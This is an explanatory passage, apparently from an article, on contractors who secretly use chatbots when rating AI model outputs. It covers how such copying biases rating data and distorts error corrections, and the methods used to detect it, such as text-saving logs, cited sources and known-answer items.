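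Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor. The company said its contracts prohibit using language models for this work and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one. The interviews are good evidence that some contractors use them anyway, but they don't show how common this is. Cox spoke to three people who worked on OpenAI projects, and an internal document mentioned projects with more than 10,000 contractors.

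A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to sometimes choosing answers at random, which mostly adds noise to the ratings, or deliberately picking the worst one, which biases them.

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an earlier 404 Media report, describes how contractors read a ChatGPT user's prompt, summarised what the user wanted, then rated and criticised several possible replies. Under their instructions, replies should give accurate help in a clear, natural and "appropriately warm" style. Contractors who use a chatbot to do this job may bring its style preferences, as well as its factual mistakes, into the ratings.

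If several raters copy the same chatbot, they will agree on its mistakes and look more reliable than they are. Copying also weakens the random-sample correction. Suppose an automatic checker reports an error rate 10 points too low, and the experts use the model behind the checker to judge 30% of their sample. Their verdicts on those claims will match the checker's, so the correction will recover only seven of the 10 points, and the data will show no sign of the remaining error.

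Detecting raters who use AI is difficult and adds the cost of paying reviewers. OpenAI's projects employed contractors to review other contractors' work. The instructions Cox obtained told these reviewers to judge the overall pattern rather than use AI-detection software, which the instructions called unreliable. Suspicious signs included repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work. Some honest raters also work fast or write that way, so strict enforcement could remove good raters.

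Gienapp and colleagues could check more closely for language-model use because they also paid people to write answers, which leaves much more evidence than clicking on a verdict. They saved the text every 300 milliseconds and looked for pasted passages, sudden jumps in length and typing without corrections. They caught several people using language models in a pilot, and later had to replace 86 answers after workers failed checks for spam or writing tools. Workers had an obvious incentive to use a model, since they earned $2.50 for an answer that GPT-4o could write for less than three cents.

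Organisers can ask raters for the source and passage behind each verdict, as Niwa and colleagues did, so that a reviewer can check whether the passage exists and supports the verdict. Known-answer items also help, but they should include errors that current chatbots miss, since a rater who copies from a chatbot will pass the rest.

DeepFact's specialists became more accurate when they reviewed an AI checker's evidence, but they had already recorded their own verdicts, and the researchers knew which checker they were using. Organisers who expect raters to consult a chatbot anyway could copy this procedure and keep both verdicts to measure how often the chatbot corrected or misled a rater.
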